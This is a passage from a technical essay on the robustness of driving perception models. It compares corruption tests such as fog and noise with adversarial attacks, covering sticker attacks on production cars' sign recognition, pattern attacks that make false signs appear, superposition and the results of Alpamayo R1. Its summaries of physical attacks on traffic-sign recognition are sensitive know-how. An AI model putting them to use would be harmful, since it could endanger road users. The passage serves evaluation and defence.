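| Car 2, stop signs | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limits | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limits | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limits | 6 | 0 |

Two of the 30 set-ups worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models. One method with a reported success rate of 89.8% failed on every car. Another had a reported rate of only 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. Results on research models therefore did not predict which attacks would work on the cars.

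Three runs per set-up are few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful set-ups failed in all 84 runs, so probably few of those attacks were even moderately effective. Wang and colleagues ran the tests at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in bright sun. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the US market for cars that read signs. That estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

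### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues think one major cause of the low success rate may be a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars stored the sign and its position until they passed that position, however long that took.

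This makes it harder to hide a sign. The attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember it. An attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there, called an appearing attack, has the opposite advantage and needs to work only once. Suppose a car gets n separate chances to read a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. If the chances are independent, then

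$$P(\text{hiding succeeds})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{appearing succeeds})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With five chances, the difference is large:

| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The chances are not independent, because a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. The gap is therefore smaller than in the table, and it would disappear if the attack always worked either at every distance or at none. Wang and colleagues applied their own version of this reasoning to published attacks. Some attacks had appeared to succeed 50% to 90% of the time, but their success rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model's weights.

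But memory can't fully explain the road results. All six attempts to hide a stop sign from Car 1 failed even though it did not remember signs, and the only car that the attacks fooled, Car 2, did remember them. Differences between the cars' models and those the researchers used to design the stickers may have mattered just as much.

The low overall rate also applies only to hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested appearing attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands, with two types of sign. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as a stop sign or a speed limit sign. An attacker could print one on a T-shirt,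 a billboard or the back of a van.

Spatial memorization would explain the contrast with 6.67%, but the two studies also used different attack methods, cars and conditions. Two researchers worked on both, so the studies are not independent. Together with the Harman experiment, they show that an outsider without the model's weights can sometimes fool a production car reliably, though success on one car is weak evidence that an attack would work on another.

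These experiments weaken the access argument, but they don't make small pixel changes more realistic. A manufacturer worried about stickers and posters would learn more from driving a car past printed patterns than from running PGD with a budget of 8 steps on stored images.

### Do safety standards mandate corruption tests?

"Mandate" is too strong a word for the documents that Priyadershi and Frtunikj name. ISO 21448 is an international standard that binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract requires it. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, such as a camera that can't see far enough in fog. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the system under them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not prescribe a set of synthetic corruptions or a passing score. NHTSA's 2017 guidance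 on automated driving is also voluntary. It recommends that developers define the weather in which a system can operate, and it treats cybersecurity as a separate safety topic.

ISO 21448 does support the realism argument in one respect, because it excludes cybersecurity threats. But another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers those, so the exclusion is a division of labour and not a judgement that attacks matter less. The main documents differ in subject and legal force:

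| Document | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a design, including in bad weather | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for vehicles | Voluntary, but useful as evidence of compliance with UN Regulation 155 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity as a condition of vehicle approval | Binding where countries apply it, including in the EU and Japan |
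| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Binding on such systems where countries apply it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Binding, but not directly on cars under EU vehicle-approval law |

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It focuses on threats such as compromised servers, communications and software updates, and does not specify a test with adversarial images. UN Regulation 157 is closer to what Priyadershi and Frtunikj had in mind. It requires automated lane-keeping systems to detect environmental conditions that shorten the range of their sensors and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

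Article 15 of the AI Act covers both kinds of problem. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, and where appropriate their developers must also guard against adversarial examples, which the article explicitly mentions. However, the article does not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-approval law. The European Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules under that law.

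Binding performance tests may exclude bad weather. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA finalised in 2024, includes pedestrian tests in darkness but excludes tests in rain, in fog, or in daylight while driving towards a low sun. Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, also specified dry weather and visibility of more than a kilometre in its braking protocols up to 2025. A car could therefore pass these tests without encountering the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

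In the United States, legal pressure on performance in fog comes partly from safety-defect law, which lets NHTSA investigate after problems appear and can lead to a recall. Tesla is legally required to answer the July letter. If it doesn't, it can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What if fog is outside the design domain?

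Another difficulty with appealing to the operational design domain is that fog may fall outside it, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves note. If a manufacturer designs a system only for clear weather, nobody expects it to keep driving well in dense fog, but it must still recognise the fog and respond safely by warning the driver, slowing down or stopping.

The same foggy image therefore needs a different pass mark depending on the domain:

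| Is this fog within the design domain? | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The car keeps planning a safe path | The path becomes unsafe |
| No | The car detects the fog and hands over or stops safely | The car carries on without warning |

A benchmark that measures only path error applies the first row to every image. It could give a good score to a car that keeps driving through fog it was never designed for, as long as its planned path stays close to the recorded one.

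The boundary of the domain can also be unclear to drivers. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain whether several public statements match what FSD can do, including the company's statement that it can drive in "whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's that it can operate in all conditions. If a company promises performance in any weather, its tests should cover all kinds of weather, even if a technical document specifies a narrower range.

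### Can an attack be reproducible?

Fixed corruption recipes and PGD attacks are both easy to repeat. If a tester publishes the weights, images, loss, budget, step size, number of steps and random seed, another laboratory can run the same PGD attack and should get almost the same result. Gaussian noise also needs a seed, because the software draws it at random. Repeatability therefore depends mostly on whether testers record these settings, rather than on whether they use corruptions or attacks.

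Fixed recipes do make it easier to compare models. If two planners are tested on the same foggy images and one does better, the difference can't come from the fog. PGD alters the images separately for each planner, so the difference could also arise because the search worked better on one of them, for instance if the other masks its gradients.

But a test can be exactly repeatable and still be inaccurate. The wording of Alpamayo R1's explanations is partly random, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run to start the clean and corrupted runs from the same point. They conclude that random variation did not contribute to the changes they measured in the explanations.

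That conclusion goes too far. Suppose the model gives "slow" a probability of 51% on the clean image and 49% on the foggy one, and the random draw falls between the two. The model then writes "slow" for the clean image and another word for the foggy one, and the rest of the text may differ too. With most other draws, it would have written the same word both times. Fixing the seed makes the comparison repeatable, but the result still depends on the seed chosen. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how much the explanations vary without any corruption.

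Reproducibility also has no bearing on realism. A test with upside-down photographs is perfectly repeatable, even though driving cameras rarely record such images. Reproducibility is a good reason to choose one benchmark over another for comparing models, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark resembles real driving conditions.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

Even if the claim about frequency is true, it may be the wrong basis for judging attacks. Unlike fog, an attacker can look for the junction where a car is weakest and return there because the last attack caused a crash. Past frequency is a reasonable guide to next year's weather but a poor guide to attacks, which could become common soon after someone finds one that works and has a reason to use it.

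In a hypothetical fleet, all the cars run the same model. Together they pass a million ordinary signs a day and misread one. Someone then finds a pattern that the model misreads on 40% of passes and puts it beside a road that 1,000 of these cars use every day. Daily errors rise from 1 to about 401, although the pattern is at only one place in the road network.

In recent experiments, attackers have even more control over timing. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the target car and displays patches that steer it towards a chosen destination. The attack, JackZebra, tracks both vehicles and switches patches as they move. It worked on 34 of 39 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, and the researchers also tested it on a small robot car. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear the patches on their T-shirts. They can walk alongside a slow car to stay in view, and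 switch the attack off by moving apart. Neither attack has worked on a production car in traffic, but both avoid the weakness of a fixed poster, which works only if the right car passes at the right angle.

The best reply comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who argue that attackers also have budgets and choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, and that defenders put the most likely threats first. An attacker can make cars miss a stop sign by covering it with a bag, or make them stop by stepping into the road. Neither method requires a graphics processor, a substitute model or 1,500 trial designs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

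In the Harman experiment, each design took between one and four minutes to compute, so 1,500 designs would have taken roughly 25 to 100 hours if the computer handled them one at a time. The researchers also had to build the television test, print full-size signs and find a track. Even an attack that fools the detector may not make the car do anything dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracked objects over time and planned its movements.

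The reply is convincing for crude sabotage, but less so when the attacker wants to stay unnoticed. Human drivers can see that a bag is covering a stop sign, and someone may remove it. A DiffSign pattern looks like an advertisement, may stay up for weeks and affects only cars that misread it. Repeating a successful attack is also much cheaper, because anyone with the file can print another copy, which will probably work on other cars with the same software.

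Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers can judge such threats without waiting for crash statistics. They estimate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, which can include the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and opportunity it requires. Altering a car's camera feed by 8 steps per pixel is a low priority by these criteria, because an intruder who could do it would have easier ways to attack the car. A printed pattern that has already fooled production cars from two brands is worth testing, even though nobody has yet used one maliciously.

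## What does each test reveal about a model's weaknesses?

An image classifier can correctly label 99 out of 100 heavily speckled copies of a photograph and still fail on a copy whose changes nobody can see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that geometry explains much of this. If a model makes even occasional errors on images with random noise added, we should expect it to also make errors on images much closer to the original.

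### How far away is the nearest error?

We can treat the 224 by 224 colour image from earlier as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each of its values. The distance between two such images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically shifts each value by about 0.1, or 25 steps out of 255. Over the whole image, this puts the noisy version at a distance of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, from the original.

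If the model is linear, a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong, and only movement straight towards that boundary can cause an error. The noise is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, so it moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The rest of the movement is parallel to the boundary and does no harm.

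If the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must lie at the distance that the noise exceeds 1% of the time, which for a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23. An attacker who knows the right direction can cover this distance with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. Spread evenly over the image, this change would shift each value by about 0.15 on a 255-step scale.

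In general, if p is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the distance is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For the same image and noise, this gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Length of the noise divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 300 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 170 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 130 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 80 |

Cutting a model's error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, a 10,000-fold improvement, only doubles the distance to the nearest input it gets wrong. A nearly perfect score in a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand an attack.

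Real networks have curved boundaries, so for a clean image the formula is only an estimate. For noisy images, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to any model. If a model gets a share p of the noisy copies wrong, and p is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. In the example, that distance is 0.23. No boundary with the same error rate can keep errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat one does.

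The theorem requires Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong for every pixel value, so it doesn't cover fog or blur. It also measures total distance, whereas most of the attacks described earlier limit the change to each value separately. The error rate p must come from many noisy copies of a single image. If a classifier always fails on one photograph in a hundred and never on the other 99, its overall error rate in noise is 1%, but the theorem gives no distance for those 99. The theorem guarantees that a nearby error exists, but not that an attacker can find it.

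Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary estimate on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the estimate.

However, the estimate can be far off for a single photograph. An ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted an image labelled "poodle" at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, an attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

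The theorem also implies that if half of the noisy copies in the example were more than 0.5 from the nearest error, the error rate in noise would have to be below one in three million. A defence that really moves errors away from noisy images must therefore also make the model more accurate in noise.

A noise test is a quick check on claimed defences. Ford and colleagues ran one on several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing the test can suggest gradient masking but can't prove it, because a defence might move errors away from clean images without moving them away from noisy ones. Similarly, an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits became more robust to small adversarial changes but did no better in noise.

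Ford and colleagues urged developers of adversarial defences to report corruption scores as well. Some now do. For example, *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports competitive results on both kinds of test.

### Fine detail and broad shading

Adversarial robustness is closely linked to robustness to noise, but not to every corruption. Ford and colleagues tested two kinds of training meant to make classifiers more robust. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images. The other, adversarial training, attacks the model as it learns and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10, both improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe low-contrast setting,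 an ordinary classifier was 85.66% accurate, while an adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues was 55.29% accurate.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explained this pattern with spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad differences, such as the shift from a bright sky to a dark road. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and sharp edges.

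Fog and contrast changes mostly affect an image's low frequencies. Blur removes fine detail, which is in the high frequencies. Gaussian noise obscures that detail because the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural images have little energy at the high ones.

Yin and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained classifiers were much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the researchers instead added random patterns containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

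Ordinary classifiers can get a lot of information from fine detail that people barely notice. Yin and colleagues trained some on ImageNet pictures that kept only the high frequencies. The pictures looked almost blank, but the classifiers still got more than half of them right. Attacks on ordinary models tend to change fine detail, so adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on it and more on broad shading, which fog disturbs.

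One of their experiments shows that frequency is only part of the explanation. They created random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a classifier on images with this noise added. As expected, the classifier became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. One possible reason is that fog also reduces the scene's contrast, which added noise does not imitate.

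Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proved that splitting a model's gradient into waves gives its sensitivity to each frequency. A tester with white-box access can therefore get the model's whole sensitivity profile for an image from one backward pass, without adding the waves one by one. They found that the profile depends on the training data and the network's design as well as the training method, so engineers should measure it for each model rather than assume that the 2019 pattern applies.

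The conflict between fog and attacks also appears in models from other developers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, compare four CIFAR-10 classifiers in the strongest fog. Their attack scores come from AutoAttack, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255:

| Classifier | Clean images | Strongest fog | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 (2019) | 87.0% | 38.8% | 49.3% |
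| Adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 89.7% | 31.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-34-20 (2020) | 85.3% | 22.0% | 53.4% |

The adversarially trained classifiers are 5 to 9 points less accurate on clean images but 36 to 52 points less accurate in fog, so their lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of the gap in fog. These models are old, however. The best CIFAR-10 entry in a May 2026 copy of the leaderboard scores 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on clean images, so newer training methods have almost eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. They may also have reduced the loss in fog.

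### More concepts than dimensions

Research suggests that the way networks store information may be one reason they are so sensitive to certain changes. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and many researchers think a concept, such as "wheel" or "fur", corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. If there are more concepts than numbers, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap. This is called superposition. It lets a network store more concepts, but activating one concept also slightly activates or suppresses others.

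In an ordinary image, few concepts are active at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 100 concepts each overlap with "pedestrian" by 0.05, and a change to the image raises or lowers each of them by 0.1. The pedestrian score typically moves by 0.05 if the directions are random, but by 0.5 if the attacker chooses them so that all the effects push the score the same way.

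Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this explanation on small artificial networks in which they could control the overlap. The changes PGD found closely matched those their theory predicted. When the network had a separate dimension for each class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and squeezed the information through a narrow layer just before the output. They measured accuracy on clean images, on CIFAR-10-C and under PGD with a budget of 2 steps:

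| Width of the narrow layer | Clean images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 numbers | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 numbers | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 numbers | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

As the layer narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy, staying between 85% and 87% of it. Accuracy under attack was low at every width and barely changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that low capacity alone does not explain vulnerability to attacks, because if it did, robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks should have declined together.

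The table supports the view that the two weaknesses have different causes. A narrow layer discards information the classifier needs to tell categories apart, so it does worse on both clean and corrupted images. Widening the layer preserves this information but does little to stop an attacker from pushing the image across a nearby boundary. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* gives some further support for a link between capacity and performance on corrupted images, as it reports a weak tendency for larger versions of most of its segmentation models to do better on them.

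But the table isn't good evidence that superposition in the narrow layer caused the vulnerability. In similar classifiers, the average overlap between category directions was 0.61 when the layer had two numbers and 0.12 when it had ten. If overlap were the main cause, a fivefold reduction should have made the attacks much less successful, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Overlap in earlier layers or a different cause could explain why the widest version was still so easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is sufficient to create the vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

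A better-controlled comparison would change the overlap while holding clean accuracy steady. The ResNet-50 classifiers come close to this because their clean accuracy stayed above 94% even with two numbers. Running both robustness tests on them would therefore be informative.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the same link in reverse, by checking whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It did in toy networks. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet-18 image classifiers, so they used a second network to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of concepts. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained classifiers, which is consistent with those classifiers having less superposition. Because Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in the image classifiers, the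 experiment doesn't show that superposition made the classifiers vulnerable.

They suggest thinking of ordinary training as reducing the average interference, and adversarial training as reducing the worst interference an attacker could create. This would explain why a network can do well on ordinary images even though its concepts overlap in ways an attacker can exploit.

### Does training for one test help with the other?

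Two studies from 2019 appeared to disagree about whether robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to corruptions are related. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the overall corruption score. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

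Laugros and colleagues trained classifiers to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One had ordinary training, another also trained on ten common changes, and a third trained on PGD attacks with budgets between about 1 and 13 steps out of 255. The ten changes included noise, blur, contrast loss, rotation and covering part of the image. The scores are accuracy on changed images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss:

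| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on common changes | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| White-box PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The results are strong evidence that making a model robust to common image changes does not protect it from white-box attacks. Training on ten such changes nearly eliminated the losses they caused but gave almost no protection from the attacks.

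In the other direction, "independent" is misleading. The average score stayed at 0.85 after PGD training because large gains on noise and blur offset losses on other corruptions. PGD training helped with noise and blur almost as much as training on them directly, but it made the classifier clearly worse at handling changes in brightness and contrast. Both studies therefore found the same pattern across corruptions, and their different conclusions partly reflect which corruptions each included in its average.

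The strength of adversarial training also affects how well a model handles corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training on ImageNet made classifiers less robust to corruptions, especially fog and contrast. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had usually taken ready-made models without adjusting the perturbation budget used in training, and they varied it on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave about 75% accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 step raised this to 82.7%, but the standard budget of 8 steps lowered it to 73.8%.

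Kireev and colleagues explain that adversarial training with a large perturbation budget reduces accuracy on clean images, which also reduces accuracy on corrupted ones. So the budget that protects best against attacks is not the best one for corruptions.

They then compared several training methods, choosing the best settings for each. The second set of results comes from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories with much larger pictures than CIFAR-10:

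| Training | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with a consistency penalty | 88.6% | 59.3% |

AugMix combines several ordinary image changes, and the penalty discourages the model from giving different answers to altered copies of the same picture. On the larger images, adversarial training barely helped, while AugMix added almost 12 points. An engineer who cares only about corruptions would do better with varied image changes than with adversarial training alone. The results in the two noise rows warrant some caution because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

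Adding noise to every training image can make a model too specialised. Kireev and colleagues found that a classifier trained at one noise strength worked best near that strength, and that its loss rose when the noise was weaker or stronger. Nearly all the noise samples lie at about the same distance from the original image, so training on them does not control the model's behaviour at shorter distances. Adversarial training searches the whole region up to its budget. Including clean images in training also largely fixed the overspecialisation.

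Adversarial training can help with corruptions far larger than its budget, although its protection from attacks extends little beyond that budget. Kireev and colleagues also trained with a limit on the total distance from the original image, and the corruptions were roughly ten times that distance away. Accuracy still improved on average for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions, but it fell again for fog and contrast.

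*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe images and answer questions about them. Models that used image encoders from AdvXL, a family of large adversarially trained encoders, handled every type and severity of corruption better than other robust models. Because the comparison was with other robust models, it doesn't show whether adversarial training beats ordinary training on corruptions.

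*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) ran both tests on medical image classifiers. ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance under corruptions and 30% under PGD, while ZACH-ViT kept 92% and 18%. ABMIL retained the largest share of any model on both tests. This is at most weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are linked, because ABMIL started from a lower clean score on most of the datasets and the paper tested too few models to establish a correlation.

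The evidence for a link between adversarial and corruption robustness is strongest for noise and blur, for small training budgets and for small images such as those in CIFAR-10. Adversarial robustness carries over much less to fog, contrast and brightness, and performance on these can even decline. Training on ordinary corruptions doesn't reliably protect a model from white-box attacks. The exception is Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues found gave moderate protection, as the geometry of noise would suggest.

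### Working out why a model failed

A model may fail on a corrupted image because the image no longer contains enough information or because the model never learned to use what remains. An engineer can tell which by training a copy of the model on the same kind of corruption and testing it on new corrupted images. In Laugros and colleagues' experiment, training on the common changes raised the contrast score from 0.87 to 0.98. The low-contrast images must therefore have contained almost all the information the classifier needed, and its original failures came mostly from a gap in its training.

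If the retrained model still fails, the cause is less clear. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with strong Gaussian noise. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise. The noise may have hidden some of the objects, or the classifier may have memorised its training images instead of learning a rule that works on new ones. Asking people to label the same images would help to separate these explanations, because the noise has not hidden an object that people can still recognise.

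When a model misses a van in fog, training it on more foggy images can help if the van is faint but still visible. If the fog has reduced the van's contrast below the camera's noise, the image may not contain enough information to detect the van, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

Some corruption failures have a third cause, which is the same kind of oversensitivity that attacks exploit. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise and tested it on noisy images before and after JPEG compression. The compression made differences that are hard for people to see, but the results changed greatly:

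| Training | Gaussian noise, uncompressed | Gaussian noise, then compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noisy images raised the classifier's score by 27 points on uncompressed images but by fewer than 4 on compressed ones. The compressed images still showed the same objects, so the classifier had apparently adapted to the exact texture of the noise. Testing only on uncompressed images would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness for a camera that compresses its pictures.

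An attack with a small budget gives more direct evidence of oversensitivity. If people see no difference between the original and the attacked image, the object is still visible, so the attack must have succeeded by changing the image in a direction to which the model reacts too strongly.

An engineer can split the gradient into frequencies to see whether the model overreacts to fine texture or to broad shading. The category scores can also show which concepts overlap. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, an attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as expected from the overlap between those categories.

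Training on more photographs of bad weather is unlikely to remove this kind of weakness, because training on common image changes gave Laugros and colleagues' classifiers almost no protection against white-box PGD. Adversarial training is a more direct remedy, but the classifiers that gained the most protection from attacks often lost accuracy on the fog and contrast tests. An engineer who uses it on a driving model should therefore repeat those tests afterwards.

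## What have corruption tests shown about driving systems?

Corruption tests have shown that a driving system can score well on average on damaged images and still have serious weaknesses. Two studies from 2026 provide the most detail. Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered the images in 1,996 recorded driving scenes and compared the paths Alpamayo R1 planned. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco corrupted the live sensor data of a car driving on a public street.

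In the recorded scenes, the average path error rose only slightly, but it rose more in some safety-critical situations. The model's written explanations did not indicate that the images were degraded. On the street, some corruptions that had barely affected steering in offline tests made the car lose control or hit an obstacle.

### Alpamayo R1 in noise, fog and changed light

For each scene, Alpamayo R1 planned the next 6.4 seconds as 64 waypoints and wrote a short explanation of the plan. Software applied each corruption to all the camera views at once. In the table, path error is the average distance between the planned and recorded waypoints. An explanation counts as changed if any word differs from the explanation for the clean images. The last column shows how often the planned path moved by more than 5 metres, though the measure of movement needs some care to interpret.

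| Corruption | Path error | Explanations changed | Paths moved by over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
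| Noise, standard deviation 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, standard deviation 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The heaviest noise raised the model's average path error by 15%. Simply projecting the car forward in a straight line at its current speed gave an error of 6.32 metres, so the model kept most of its advantage over that method.

The increase in error varied between situations. It reached 0.36 metres in scenes with stop signals and 0.34 metres when the car was following another vehicle, but heavy noise added only 0.14 metres in passing manoeuvres. Vehicle following also had the lowest error on clean images, 1.75 metres, so tests on clean images alone would have made it seem one of the safest situations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the model relies heavily on the vehicle ahead being visible, which works well until the image degrades.

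The smaller effects in the table may be no larger than the variation between runs. At a noise level of 30, the error was 2.07 metres in the first set of runs and 1.97 in the second, slightly lower than the 2.01 metres for clean images in the second set. The 0.10-metre difference between the two sets is larger than the reported effect of six of the eight corruptions, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't explain it. The evidence for an effect from the heaviest noise is stronger, because the error rose by 0.30 metres in the first set and 0.22 in the second.

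The second set tested whether writing an explanation improves the plan, by running the same model with its explanation cut off after one token (a word or part of a word). The average error across all conditions was 2.33 metres without the explanation and 2.06 metres with it. This suggests that the text helps, although cutting it short may also harm the plan because the model normally writes a full explanation first. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer test might replace the explanation with meaningless text of the same length.

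### How large is a 5-metre deviation?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that a deviation of 5 metres is enough for a car to cross several lanes at highway speed. That would make the last column of the table alarming, but their formula appears to combine the movement of all 64 waypoints:

$$D=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_{64}^2}$$

Here d₁ is the distance between the first waypoints of the clean-image and corrupted-image paths, and so on. If every waypoint moves by the same distance, D is √64, or 8, times that distance, so a deviation of 5 metres means each waypoint moved by about 0.6 metres.

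Given the reported results, D cannot be an average distance per waypoint. Under the heaviest noise, the clean-image path was on average 2.00 metres from the recorded path, and the corrupted-image path was 2.30 metres from it. The two planned paths can therefore be at most 4.30 metres apart on average, but the reported deviations for this condition average about 16 metres.

A small change of speed could also cross the 5-metre threshold, even if the car stayed in the middle of its lane. This table shows what constant difference in speed would produce each deviation:

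| Reported deviation | Typical movement per waypoint | Equivalent difference in speed | Gap after 6.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
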